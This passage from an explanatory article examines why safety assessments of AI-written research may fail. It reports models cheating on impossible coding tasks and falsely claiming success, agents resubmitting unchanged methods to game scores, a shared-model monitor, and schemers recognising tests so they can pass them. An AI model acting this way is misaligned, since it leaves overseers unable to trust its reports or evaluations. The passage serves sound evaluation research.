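The first reason has the most direct support, from the earlier experiment in which training made models better at convincing human raters but no better at their tasks. The last is a prediction about future systems. Bowkis and colleagues also cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. These tests show that current systems misbehave when they cannot do what someone asks, but not that the misbehaviour is hard to find, since the testers found it. Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to expect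 reviewers to miss more errors in AI-written safety research than in human work, but they don't measure whether reviewers do, so the size of the problem is unknown.

Chen and colleagues' study illustrates how shared origins could matter. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became the reported method for any failure. But both the agents and the monitor that confirmed the cheating ran on Claude Opus 4.8. If that model tends not to recognise some kind of cheating as wrong, the monitor could miss it for the same reason the agents did it. The monitor could read the agents' written reasoning, which still tends to reveal such attempts in Opus 4.8 but may not in future models.

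### Five favourable studies that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that an assessment can be badly wrong even if every study in it is sound. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system is not scheming. If all ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten may fail.

Suppose a laboratory starts with a 20% chance that its new system is scheming, so the odds are 4 to 1 that it is not. The laboratory runs five studies, and the system passes them all. An honest system would pass each study 90% of the time and a scheming one 30% of the time, so each pass is three times as likely if the system is honest.

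The 30% figure is based on the assumption that the system cannot recognise the studies as tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, in which case a schemer would deliberately behave well and pass each study as often as an honest system does. The table shows the probability that the system is scheming, given that it has passed five studies, for different ways the laboratory might treat the assumption.

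| Treatment of the assumption | Chance that the system is scheming |
|---|---|
| Certainly true | 0.10% |
| Might be false in each study separately | 0.26% |
| True in all five studies or false in all five | 2.5% |

In the first row, five passes multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, which gives 972 to 1. In the second, a schemer passes each study 36% of the time on average, so each pass multiplies the odds by 2.5. In the third, there is a 10% chance that a schemer can recognise every study, in which case five passes provide no evidence. The final risk in the third row is about ten times as high as in the second, although a single study is equally good evidence in both.

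Adding more studies that rely on the same assumption hardly helps. If the system passed 20 of them, the chance that it was scheming would still be 2.4%. If each study relied on a separate assumption, the chance would be less than one in 100 million. AI agents can produce studies cheaply, so a laboratory could easily end up with hundreds of favourable results and far more confidence than they justify.

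The laboratory would do better to investigate the assumption. If a sixth study reduced the chance that the system can recognise the tests from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming would fall from 2.5% to about 0.35%. But the laboratory can do this only if it knows about the assumption. A shared technique is easy to spot, but studies may also share a premise that nobody has written down.

Debate between AI systems does not yet solve this problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate usually divides a claim into the steps of a logical argument, while a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain findings that depend on each other. They suggest borrowing engineering methods that map which pieces of evidence share a source of doubt. Laboratories could also use questions with known answers to test whether AI systems can combine related evidence correctly. Another proposal is to have an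 agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies for people to check closely. People would have fewer links to trace, but they would need a way to confirm that the agent had not left out anything important.
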